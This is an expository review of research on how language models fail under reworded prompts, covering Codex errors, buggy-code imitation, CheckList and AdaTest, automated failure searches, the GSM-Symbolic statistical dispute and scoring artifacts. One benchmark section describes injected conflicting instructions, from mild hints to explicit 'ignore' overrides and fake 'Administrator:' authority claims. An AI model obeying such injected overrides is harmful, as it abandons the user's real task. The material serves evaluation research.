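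Jones and Steinhardt ran a control for prompt style. They gave Codex a function called `delete_all_with_libraries` with the description underneath, in place of a bare instruction. Many of the programs still deleted too much, though harmless errors such as endless imports became much more common. Over-deletion therefore isn't limited to one style of prompt, although the style affects how often it happens. However, the new name may also have encouraged over-deletion, because "delete all with libraries" sounds more like deleting files that use any of the libraries than files that use every one, and Codex tended to follow function names.

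### Copying, common examples and shortcuts

The rewrites exposed three kinds of behaviour. Codex copied text from the prompt, such as the framing lines and the anchor functions. It tended to write programs that are probably common in its training data. It also took shortcuts, following a name instead of a description or checking for one package instead of several.

The evidence for copying is by far the strongest. It comes from large sets of problems with hidden tests, the copied lines are distinctive, and copying increases when the prompt repeats itself more closely. The evidence for shortcuts is mixed. The effect of a misleading name is very large but comes from only three very simple functions, and the deletion errors have at least two possible causes. The evidence that models favor common examples comes from a dozen pairs of operations and relies on an untested guess about GitHub.

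The four human biases are not a very good way to classify the errors. In both the framing and anchoring experiments, Codex repeats code from earlier in the prompt, so the two experiments are more like each other than like their counterparts in psychology. The availability errors might come from function names. Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that they have not found the causes. They write that their framing result could reflect something like the framing effect or just a tendency towards "structured repetition".

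The signatures can predict errors even when the cause of the errors is unknown, but the cause affects how widely the predictions apply. If the cause is repetition, rewording the broken attempt so that it no longer shares a line with the task should remove much of the effect. If the cause is a human-like tendency to start from a poor estimate, the effect would remain after the rewording.

### Likely text and intended text

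Codex learned to predict how code on GitHub continues. Jones and Steinhardt point out that some of its apparent failures may be the most likely continuations of unusual prompts, in which case Codex is doing what it was trained to do.

A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had argued that Codex is better described as continuing a prompt in the style of its training data than as trying to help the user. If so, it should follow confused code with more confused code and insecure code with more insecure code, even when it could do better. They tested this with prompts containing subtly buggy code, such as a loop that runs one time too many. Codex wrote worse code after these prompts than after clean examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

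The gap in code correctness between buggy and clean prompts grew as the models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses this result as a case of "unwanted imitation", notes that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy prompts. A plausible reason for the growing gap is that a model that predicts text better is also better at recognising a file that is likely to contain bugs.

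Whether to call this a failure depends on the standard. A model that continues bad code with bad code may be doing well by its training objective, but it is doing badly by the user's standard, which is whether it does what the user wants. Only the user's standard matters to someone whose files have disappeared, and Jones and Steinhardt are right to use it. The training objective matters for explaining the failure, because a model that can do the task but continues the prompt in some other way needs a different remedy from one that can't do the task.

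Chen and colleagues distinguish misalignment from incompetence. They call a model misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it could have produced the preferred output and could have told which one the user wanted. A model that lacks the ability is incompetent. By this test, the misleading names give the clearest sign of misalignment among the Codex experiments, since Codex wrote the same functions perfectly when the prompt left out the name. Anchoring gives the next clearest sign, because Codex solved many more problems without the anchor function.

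The other two experiments don't pass so easily. Codex rarely squared a sum correctly when asked to, and nobody showed that it could do so under a better prompt. It could check for two packages, but there is no evidence that it could check for five. A model that solved a third of HumanEval probably has these abilities, but the experiments don't rule out that it lacks them. None of the four experiments directly tests whether Codex could tell what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues had to assume that it could for their own experiment, because they thought it would be easy to train Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

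They also considered another explanation, that the model did poorly on buggy prompts simply because it had seen few like them. They thought this unlikely, since GitHub is full of code with small bugs. This argument is weaker for some of Jones and Steinhardt's prompts, because few real files contain a function called `product_plus_2` that is supposed to add. Given such an unusual prompt, a model may produce an answer that is neither what the user intended nor especially likely text.

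Later work on buggy code had the same difficulty. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that several models completed 41% to 55% of HumanEval functions correctly when given a sound beginning, but at most 3.1% when the beginning contained a potential bug. Even with no beginning at all, they did better than with a buggy one, completing 4% to 9%. The paper suggests that the models either failed to detect the small change and followed common patterns, or detected it but lacked the ability to work around it, because good code rarely contains examples of how to do so.

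Some cases from real projects show the influence of training data more clearly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a piece of code that had a bug until its programmers fixed it. When GPT-3.5 had to complete the same code, it wrote the buggy version. Training data often contains both old and corrected versions of a program, and a model can learn either.

But any error can be explained by saying that the model produced likely text, because under greedy decoding its output is, almost by definition, text to which it assigned high probability. The explanation is informative only if someone checks whether programmers really continue such code that way. Zhang and colleagues checked this for unfinished functions by counting them in real Python files. Jones and Steinhardt made no such count for anchor functions, contradictory names or lists of packages, so the explanation is still a guess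 in those cases.

If it is right, developers have several possible remedies. Chen and colleagues proposed removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling the data by quality and then asking the model for "high quality" code when using it. They also suggested further training on good code or on people's judgements of the model's answers. This kind of further training has since become standard, and it gives a model a second objective in addition to the original one. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes the two as in tension, with models still able to exploit cues in a prompt in ways that conflict with what their developers intended.

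## How are rewrites produced, and how is it checked that the task stayed the same?

Jones and Steinhardt devised each of their rewrites by hand, and say only that the changes "largely" preserve a prompt's meaning. Working by hand gives a researcher close control, but it is slow and covers only the changes someone has thought of. Other researchers have used templates, translation programs and language models to do more of the work. These methods can produce thousands of rewrites, too many to read closely, so the researchers also need a way to catch rewrites that accidentally changed the task.

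### Rules and templates

The simplest rewrites follow a search-and-replace rule. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies two such rules to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. One replaces the names of the people in a problem with randomly chosen ones. The other changes how numbers are written, so that "$5" becomes "5 dollars". Discarding pairs in which the change had made the problem ambiguous left 677 pairs. A "flip" is a pair in which a model solves the original but gets the rewrite wrong. The number of flips can exceed the net drop in correct answers, because the model may also solve some rewrites after getting the originals wrong.

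A template is a sentence with slots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method whose software fills the slots in every possible combination. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" yields twelve sentences from two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"). A language model can suggest more words for a slot, which the tester then sorts into groups such as positive and negative verbs.

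Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on several systems, including commercial programs that judge whether a piece of text is positive, negative or neutral. Two of its test types start from an existing text and change it:

- In an invariance test, the change should leave the output alone. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline shouldn't affect whether the tweet counts as a complaint. Google's program failed 20.8% of these tests.
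- In a directional test, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make it more positive. Google's program failed 34.6% of these tests and Microsoft's failed 0.8%.

Both types need only a prediction about how two outputs relate, so a tester can run them on text that has no recorded right answer. But a program can be consistent without being accurate. One that called every tweet neutral, for example, would pass every invariance test. CheckList therefore has a third type, the minimum functionality test, which uses simple cases with known answers. Google's program failed 76.4% of the cases in one such test built from the negation template.

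### Paraphrases

Rules and templates produce rather uniform changes. For more varied wording, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used translation programs. They translated English sentences into Portuguese and French and back again, which gave many English versions of each sentence and a probability for each version. They then scored how well a version *x′* kept the meaning of the original *x*:

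S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Here P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip turns *x* into *x′*, and P(x | x) is the probability that it returns *x* unchanged. Dividing by P(x | x) makes scores comparable between sentences. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them, so without the division each would score lower than the only good paraphrase of another sentence.

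The researchers asked crowd workers which pairs of sentences meant the same thing and used the answers to set the cut-off at 0.0008. A paraphrase could therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the unchanged sentence and still pass.

Researchers can now ask a language model for paraphrases. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model wrote five versions of nearly all of 53,966 benchmark questions, refusing only 31, mostly because of explicit content. Its instructions were to keep the meaning and to avoid negations, which makes an accidental change of meaning less likely. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of rewriting methods, instead includes a method that restates a prompt using negations, to test whether a model mishandles them, as models often do.

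### Searching for prompts that fail

Unlike these methods, a search uses the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a person and a language model, GPT-3, search for failures together. The person starts with a few tests on a topic. GPT-3 writes many similar ones, AdaTest runs them on the model under test, and the person reviews those that came closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 uses as examples in the next round.

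In one session, a user tested a sentiment classifier starting with "This is not good", which it labeled correctly. After accepting three suggestions, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labeled positive with 94% confidence. In an experiment with ten specialists, AdaTest users found about five times as many failures per minute as CheckList users. They found many failures on topics where the original CheckList tests had found almost none. For example, the classifier labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral.

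A person reviews the tests because GPT-3 often proposed ones with the wrong expected answer. For example, one test required the program not to label "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative, although it plainly is negative.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, automate the whole loop. Their system keeps a tree of test questions in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. It can branch out to a new topic or stay close to an existing question, for example by replacing a name or attribute. To choose which branch to extend, it gives each candidate question *v* under a parent *u* a score:

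Score = failure rate of v + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

The failure rate is the share of questions derived from *v* that the model got wrong, and N is the number of times the system has extended a question. The first term favours questions that often lead to failures, and the second favours questions the system has rarely extended. The constant β sets the balance between them.

A model looks worse when more paraphrases of each question are tried. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates paraphrases to expose factual errors, and compares it with an ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-3B. In one comparison, a single paraphrase from Qwen2.5-3B made 34% of previously correct answers wrong, while at least one of five paraphrases did so for 74%. Both figures are valid, but only the first resembles an accuracy drop, since the second is closer to what a determined adversary could achieve.

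### From single failures to a described category

After a search finds failures, someone has to work out what they have in common. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did this by turning paraphrases into rules. Suppose a model answers "What color is it?" correctly but fails on "Which color is it?". Their program generates several rules that would produce this change, from the broad (replace "what" with "which") to the narrow (do so only before "color"). It drops the broad rule, which would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules it picks a small set that causes many failures with little overlap, and a person decides which of these rules reveal real bugs.

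Some of the surviving rules were as simple as doubling the question mark, which turned 3% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers into wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules to repair a model that answers questions about pictures. After they added rewritten examples to its training data, its error rate on rewritten questions fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

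A replacement rule can't express a failure such as "ignores how many objects the user asked for". *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a language model to describe failures like this. Its system, MultiMon, looks for errors in CLIP, a model that many image generators have used to convert a user's text into numbers. If CLIP gives almost the same numbers for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", the generator will draw much the same picture for both, so at least one will be wrong. This is the reverse of failing an invariance test, since the output stays the same when it should change.

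MultiMon works in three steps:

1. It searches a large collection of sentences for 150 pairs that CLIP treats as nearly identical but a second model treats as different in meaning.
2. It gives the pairs to GPT-4 and asks for general types of failure, described specifically enough for someone to produce more examples.
3. It gives each description to a language model, which writes new pairs, and counts how many of them CLIP also confuses.

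The third step tests each description on new pairs, because a description may fit the failures already collected without predicting new ones. GPT-4 generated descriptions of 14 types of failure, such as ignoring negation. For 12 of these types, CLIP failed on at least half of the new pairs.

Tong and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating weaknesses described in its training data. Without the 150 pairs, the language models produced only 2 of the 14 types, and their descriptions worked much less well. Two of the researchers then judged pictures from four image generators without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of pairs from a version that started from random sentences.

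ProbeLLM adds two refinements. Before grouping failures, it attaches a short account of the error to each question, so that the groups reflect how the tested model fails as well as the topic. It then has a language model describe each group, using typical failures, failures at the group's edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help keep the description from being too broad.

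For the five models that Huang and colleagues report on, between 32% and 51% of the failures still fit no group. People rated the descriptions as faithful and useful, but that is a weaker test than MultiMon's, because a description can convince people without predicting new failures.

Other recent methods differ mainly in what they show the language model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares showing it only the questions a model answered incorrectly with showing it the correctly answered ones too. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) shows it errors already labelled by broad type and asks for narrower categories that don't overlap and could be used to classify new errors.

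### What happens to the correct answer

Sorting rewrites by how they affect the correct answer is more useful than asking whether they preserve the prompt's meaning, which is too vague a standard. For example, adding an irrelevant function to a prompt changes what the prompt says but not the task.

| The correct answer is… | Example | What the researcher must establish | What counts as a failure |
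|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | New names for the people in an arithmetic problem | That nothing relevant changed | Any other answer |
| Recomputed | New numbers in the same problem | The new correct answer | Any answer but the new one, including the old one |
| Ambiguous | "Roughly" added to a request for an exact figure | Which readings are reasonable | Only an answer that fits no reasonable reading |
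| Removed | A missing figure that the calculation needs | That no answer exists | Giving an answer without pointing out the problem |

Only rewrites in the first two rows preserve the task. Rewrites in the second row carry an extra risk, because the new answer may be wrong. ProbeLLM uses web searches and short programs to work out its answers, and human checkers judged about 94% of them correct.

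Researchers don't always distinguish between the rows. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 12,000 instructions using five strategies, all of which they call semantically equivalent. One strategy, "introducing ambiguity", adds conditions and hedges such as "roughly". If the model being tested then answers less precisely, it may simply be following the rewritten instruction.

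Their measurements show why an automatic similarity score would not catch this. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far each strategy moved it. Introducing ambiguity moved prompts least, by about 0.07 on average, while adding typos and odd spacing, which leaves the task unchanged, moved them most, by about 0.36. A filter that rejected the largest changes would therefore reject the prompts with typos and keep the ambiguous ones.

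The request "write a function that sums its inputs called product_plus_2" is harder to classify as the same task or a different one. Read literally, it has the same correct answer as a plain request for a sum. But the user might have wanted the function the name suggests and mistyped the description.

The sentence is also slightly ambiguous, because "called product_plus_2" could describe the inputs. "Write a function called product_plus_2 that sums its inputs" fixes this, but the name still conflicts with the description. To check whether that conflict changes the task, a researcher could give the reworded request to a group of programmers who haven't seen the original. The rewrite belongs in the first row if nearly all of them write a function that returns the sum, and in the third if they split or ask what the user meant.

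The first row fits the literal wording better, but Codex's errors then support only a fairly narrow conclusion about prompts in which the name and the description conflict.

### Checks by people and by models

The most direct check is to ask people. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) describes an automated search for distracting additions to questions. Five students compared 800 original questions with their rewrites. Depending on the benchmark, they judged that 87% to 94% of the rewrites meant the same as the original and that 91% to 99% had the same answer. The share with the same answer was higher on all four benchmarks, as expected when a rewrite adds material that doesn't affect the answer. On the worst benchmark, though, they judged that about one rewrite in eleven had a different answer.

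People can also show where an automatic check is too lenient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set their filter to keep only rewriting rules that preserved meaning at least 90% of the time. Experts reviewed 20 rules for each of two models. They accepted fewer than nine on average for the model that answers questions about pictures, and about 17 for a model that judges film reviews.

Because human checking is expensive, many researchers have a language model judge the rewrites and use people to check a sample. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement between its model judge and three expert annotators. But when nearly all the rewrites are sound, a judge that approved everything would also agree with the experts most of the time. Weighted kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. *Brittlebench*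 reports a weighted kappa of 0.678 for paraphrases rated on a five-point scale, which is good but leaves room for mistakes.

Even a low rate of faulty rewrites can produce a large share of the failures that a search keeps. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewrites have changed the correct answer without anyone noticing, and that the model answers all 50 correctly. The researcher, still grading against the original answers, will mark all 50 wrong. If the model fails on 10% of the other 950, that adds 95 real failures. About a third of the 145 apparent failures are then false, even though 95% of the rewrites are sound. Researchers who use a search should therefore check a sample of the failures as well as a sample of all the rewrites.

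### Seven kinds of change at five strengths

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) starts from the 100 arithmetic problems behind the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. A language model rewrote each problem in seven ways, which Golsefid calls families, at up to five levels of severity. Every stage of the test included automatic checks.

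| Family | What changes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic variation | The wording | 573 |
| Input quality | Typos and other corruption | 751 |
| Structure and format | The layout, with every word kept | 818 |
| Context interference | Irrelevant but plausible sentences | 605 |
| Context load | Longer, non-essential background | 737 |
| Conflicting instructions | Added directions that contradict the task | 600 |
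| Knowledge boundary | The question no longer has an answer | 389 |

The correct answer is supposed to stay the same in the first six families. The last family removes it, and the model should say that there is no correct answer.

A language model told to make a "level 3" change may make a milder one. Golsefid therefore measured each rewrite and filed it under the level it had actually reached. For the first five families, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

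Severity = 1 − 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters, and T is the total number of characters in the two versions. The measure is easy to reproduce, but it measures the amount of change, not the difficulty, so a long, harmless paragraph scores higher than a short, confusing clause.

The other two families need their own scales. Conflicting instructions range from mild suggestions ("perhaps") to explicit overrides ("ignore") to false claims of authority ("Administrator:"). The five knowledge-boundary levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, so a higher level isn't a stronger version of the same change.

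Each rewrite then had to pass several checks. One confirmed that it kept the numbers needed for the answer. For four families, a language model also checked that the rewrite entailed the original, meaning that if the rewrite is true, the original must be too. Entailment doesn't guarantee the same answer. If a problem says that Anna bought five apples and asks how many she has, adding "She then ate some of them" leaves the original statement true but changes the answer. A language-model judge therefore also checked that any added material was irrelevant or non-essential. For conflicting instructions, this judge was the only check on meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (about 79%) passed.

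Golsefid summarises each model's results with three measures: accuracy at each level, stability and the collapse point. Stability is accuracy with more weight on the rewrites that changed more of the text. The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems:

Collapse point = min{k : accuracy at level k < 0.80 × accuracy on the originals}

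The threshold is 78.4% for o4-mini, which solved 98.0% of the originals, and 57.8% for phi4-mini, which solved 72.3%. The table gives stability as a percentage, with the collapse point in brackets where there was one.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (accuracy) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Semantic variation | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
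| Input quality | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (2) |
| Structure and format | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Context interference | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (1) | 72.9 |
| Context load | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (5) | 74.0 (5) | 69.2 (2) | 56.1 (4) |
| Knowledge boundary | 69.5 (3) | 66.2 (3) | 70.9 (3) | 76.8 (5) |

None of the four models was a leading one by August 2026, but o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled every change of wording, typing, layout and background. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant material, while the weaker phi4-mini did not collapse at that level. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference. Part of the difference might come from the instructions, since phi4-mini received a different answer format from the other three.

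phi4-mini even did better with extra background than on the original problems. The checks might help to explain this. If rewrites of the harder problems failed them more often, the surviving tests would be easier on average than the 100 originals. Comparing each rewrite with its own original would remove that effect.

All four models' accuracy fell sharply under conflicting instructions, but these rewrites raise the same doubt as `product_plus_2`. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct even when the prompt contains an instruction to override it. A model that follows that instruction is marked wrong, though its mistake may be in which instruction it chose rather than in its arithmetic.

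The clearest weakness was on unanswerable questions. The models recognised 92% to 95% of questions with missing information and 78% to 90% of those citing fabricated evidence. On questions with an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognised only 7% to 8%, while phi4-mini recognised 47%. The prompt had told all four models to explain the problem if a question rested on a false or impossible premise. GPT-4o mini scored all the answers, including its own, and Golsefid recommends checking such judgements against human ones.

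## When does an accuracy drop show a real weakness?

A rewrite that keeps the task the same can still lower accuracy without revealing a weakness in the model. The drop may be due to chance, the rewritten items may be harder, the scoring may reject correct answers, or the researcher may have chosen the items in a way that makes a drop almost certain. To show a real weakness, a researcher has to rule out these explanations and then find which part of the rewrite causes the drop.

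### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original prompts and 74 of their rewrites, a drop of 6 points. That figure doesn't reveal how many answers changed. Here the model loses 12 items that it had solved and gains 6 that it had failed:

| | Rewrite correct | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | 68 | 12 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 14 |

The other 82 items come out the same both times, so the evidence of harm lies entirely in the 18 that changed. If the rewrite merely unsettled borderline answers, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability that 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6, in either direction, is

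p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* heads. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, and 0.24 is nowhere near that.

The same 6-point drop would be significant (p ≈ 0.03) if the model had lost 6 items and gained none. It would also be significant if the test had ten times as many items, with 120 lost and 60 gained. Readers can't distinguish these cases if researchers report only the two accuracy figures.

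A high p-value doesn't show that the rewrite is harmless either. In the example, an approximate 95% interval for the true effect runs from a 2-point gain to a 14-point drop, so the experiment is too small to determine whether the rewrite lowers accuracy.

Even under greedy decoding, rewriting a prompt can change answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Any rewrite shifts the model's probabilities a little, which is enough to change the answer when two answers are almost equally probable. Many trivial changes seem to affect answers this way. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect, and that no one kind of change was consistently harder than the others.

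A researcher can measure how much answer flipping to expect. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes comparing the rewrite being tested with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, or with a version that begins with a fixed, irrelevant sentence. It also describes running the unchanged prompt repeatedly with random token choice to see how much the answers vary on their own. If a rewrite lowers accuracy no more than these controls do, its particular content probably isn't the cause of the drop.

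### A hundred problems in fifty versions

The best-known dispute over whether an accuracy drop is due to chance concerns a benchmark of rewritten arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a range, and the templates included conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Software then filled in each template 50 times and recomputed the answer, producing 5,000 variants. The researchers read ten variants of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

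Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that most did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between sets of variants, each containing one variant of every problem. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. The researchers suggested that the models were reproducing steps seen in training rather than reasoning logically.

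The spread between sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce it. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3 points. A model with an independent 79% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 100.

To test the drop, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on the 50 sets with the score on the original questions, which they treated as a fixed number. The difference was significant for most models. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the test should allow for uncertainty in the scores on both datasets. The original score comes from only 100 questions. At that sample size, a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a drop of a few points is unremarkable.

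In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that an ideal reasoner either can or can't solve a given problem, with no element of chance. For example, a pupil who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problem will score 50% every time on a test with ten of each. Likewise, a model that understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters' names are. But Gemma2-9B sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form.

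This reply is reasonable, but it supports a different claim. Inconsistent answers show that a model's grasp of a problem is unreliable, whether the changes are losses or gains, but not that accuracy fell. In the paired example, all 18 changes are evidence of inconsistency, while only the excess of 12 losses over 6 gains is evidence of a drop.

### Allowing for the difficulty of each problem

McNemar's test works when each original problem has one rewrite. If 100 problems have 50 variants each, the 5,000 answers aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a model that can't solve a problem will probably fail most of its variants.

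Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights, and analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model. This is a statistical model (not a language model) that gives every template its own level of difficulty, then estimates one shift that applies to all the variants:

log(odds of a correct answer) = overall level + template's difficulty + shift for variants

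The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The shift is usually reported as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and anything below 1 means the variants are harder for the model. For example, the odds ratio for gemma-2-9b was 0.43, so if it would solve the original form of a template 90% of the time, it would solve about 79% of the variants.

To measure the uncertainty of each estimate, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and estimated the shift again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If the estimate had been negative in some draws and positive in many others, the result would have depended heavily on which problems were in the benchmark.

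Accuracy changed significantly in only 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests at the 0.05 threshold, about one would be significant by chance if no model had really changed, so the results need a correction for multiple testing. After the correction, only phi-2's change was still significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other 19 models may also have been affected. In the published figures, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than their variants, or if many of the models had seen them in training, nearly all the scores would fall. The experiment has little power to distinguish these possibilities. More variants per template would hardly help, since the uncertainty comes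 mostly from having so few original problems.

The two sets of results also disagree about individual models. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, while Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3. Długosz and colleagues suggest that differences in model versions and prompt details may explain this. Another possibility is an error in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, which gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants (25.6%), although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions.

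### Were the variants harder?

A drop that isn't due to chance can still come from harder questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the number of digits in the answers and concluded that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". Długosz and colleagues looked at the numbers in the questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones, with the two distributions differing by up to 12 percentage points.

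To see whether this mattered, they gave each question a score for how much its numbers demand:

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n written as digits in the question

A question containing 10 and 1,000, for example, scores 1 + 3 = 4. They added γ to the mixed-effects model, which then estimates how much harder the variants are than originals with similar numbers. The table shows the eight language models whose drops were significant before the correction for multiple tests.

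| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for γ | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
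| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant, but the odds ratios changed by different amounts. Larger numbers seem to explain about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. For gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, the estimate hardly changes, and it loses significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

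The clearest evidence about arithmetic comes from a different test, in which Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short Python function for each problem and let the computer do the calculation. In this format phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Evidently it could work out which calculation a variant needed but had trouble carrying it out, which is a real weakness but not an inability to reason.

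Arithmetic errors can't explain the whole accuracy drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and one error makes the answer wrong, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. The model's accuracy dropped by 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the re-evaluation. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for a modest part of the drop if the first figure is right, or most of it if the second is.

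Accuracy could also drop because the model memorised the original problems. If the model saw a problem and its answer in training, the original is easier for it than any new version, and the lower score on the variants is closer to its real ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy stayed much closer to the original score when they changed only the names than when they changed only the numbers. Memorisation could explain this, because a renamed problem has the same numerical answer, so a model that remembered the answer would still get it right. Harder arithmetic in the problems with new numbers could explain it about equally well.

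Some of the benchmark's other versions are deliberately harder. To a problem about the price of a phone call, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount for large bills. Gemma2-9b-it solved 79.1% of the ordinary variants, 68.1% of those with one extra condition and 41.8% of those with two. These variants are useful for testing how a model handles longer problems, but they aren't task-preserving rewrites, because the added conditions change the answer and the work needed to reach it.

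### When the scoring is at fault

For several years, researchers reported that models were extremely sensitive to prompt format. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a finding by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that formatting alone can change accuracy by tens of points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which labelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

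Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring caused much of this. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to each option, ignoring what it writes. Other scoring programs search the output for an answer in one exact form. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in other words. If rewriting a prompt changes how the model phrases its answers, the model's score can fall even though the answers are just as good.

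They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The templates differed in instruction wording and option format, but the task was the same. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, and also used a language model as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to check whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

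With the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The judge also made model rankings more stable. For the four openly available models, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

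A judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the ordinary scoring program can match equal expressions that are written differently, and its results were as stable as the judge's. HumanEval's hidden tests can similarly accept correct programs that are written differently.

*JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions made its verdicts less consistent on all four tasks examined, by more than randomness in its output would explain. Researchers should therefore give the judge the same instructions for original and rewritten prompts, because otherwise a change in the judge's behavior could be mistaken for a change in the model's.

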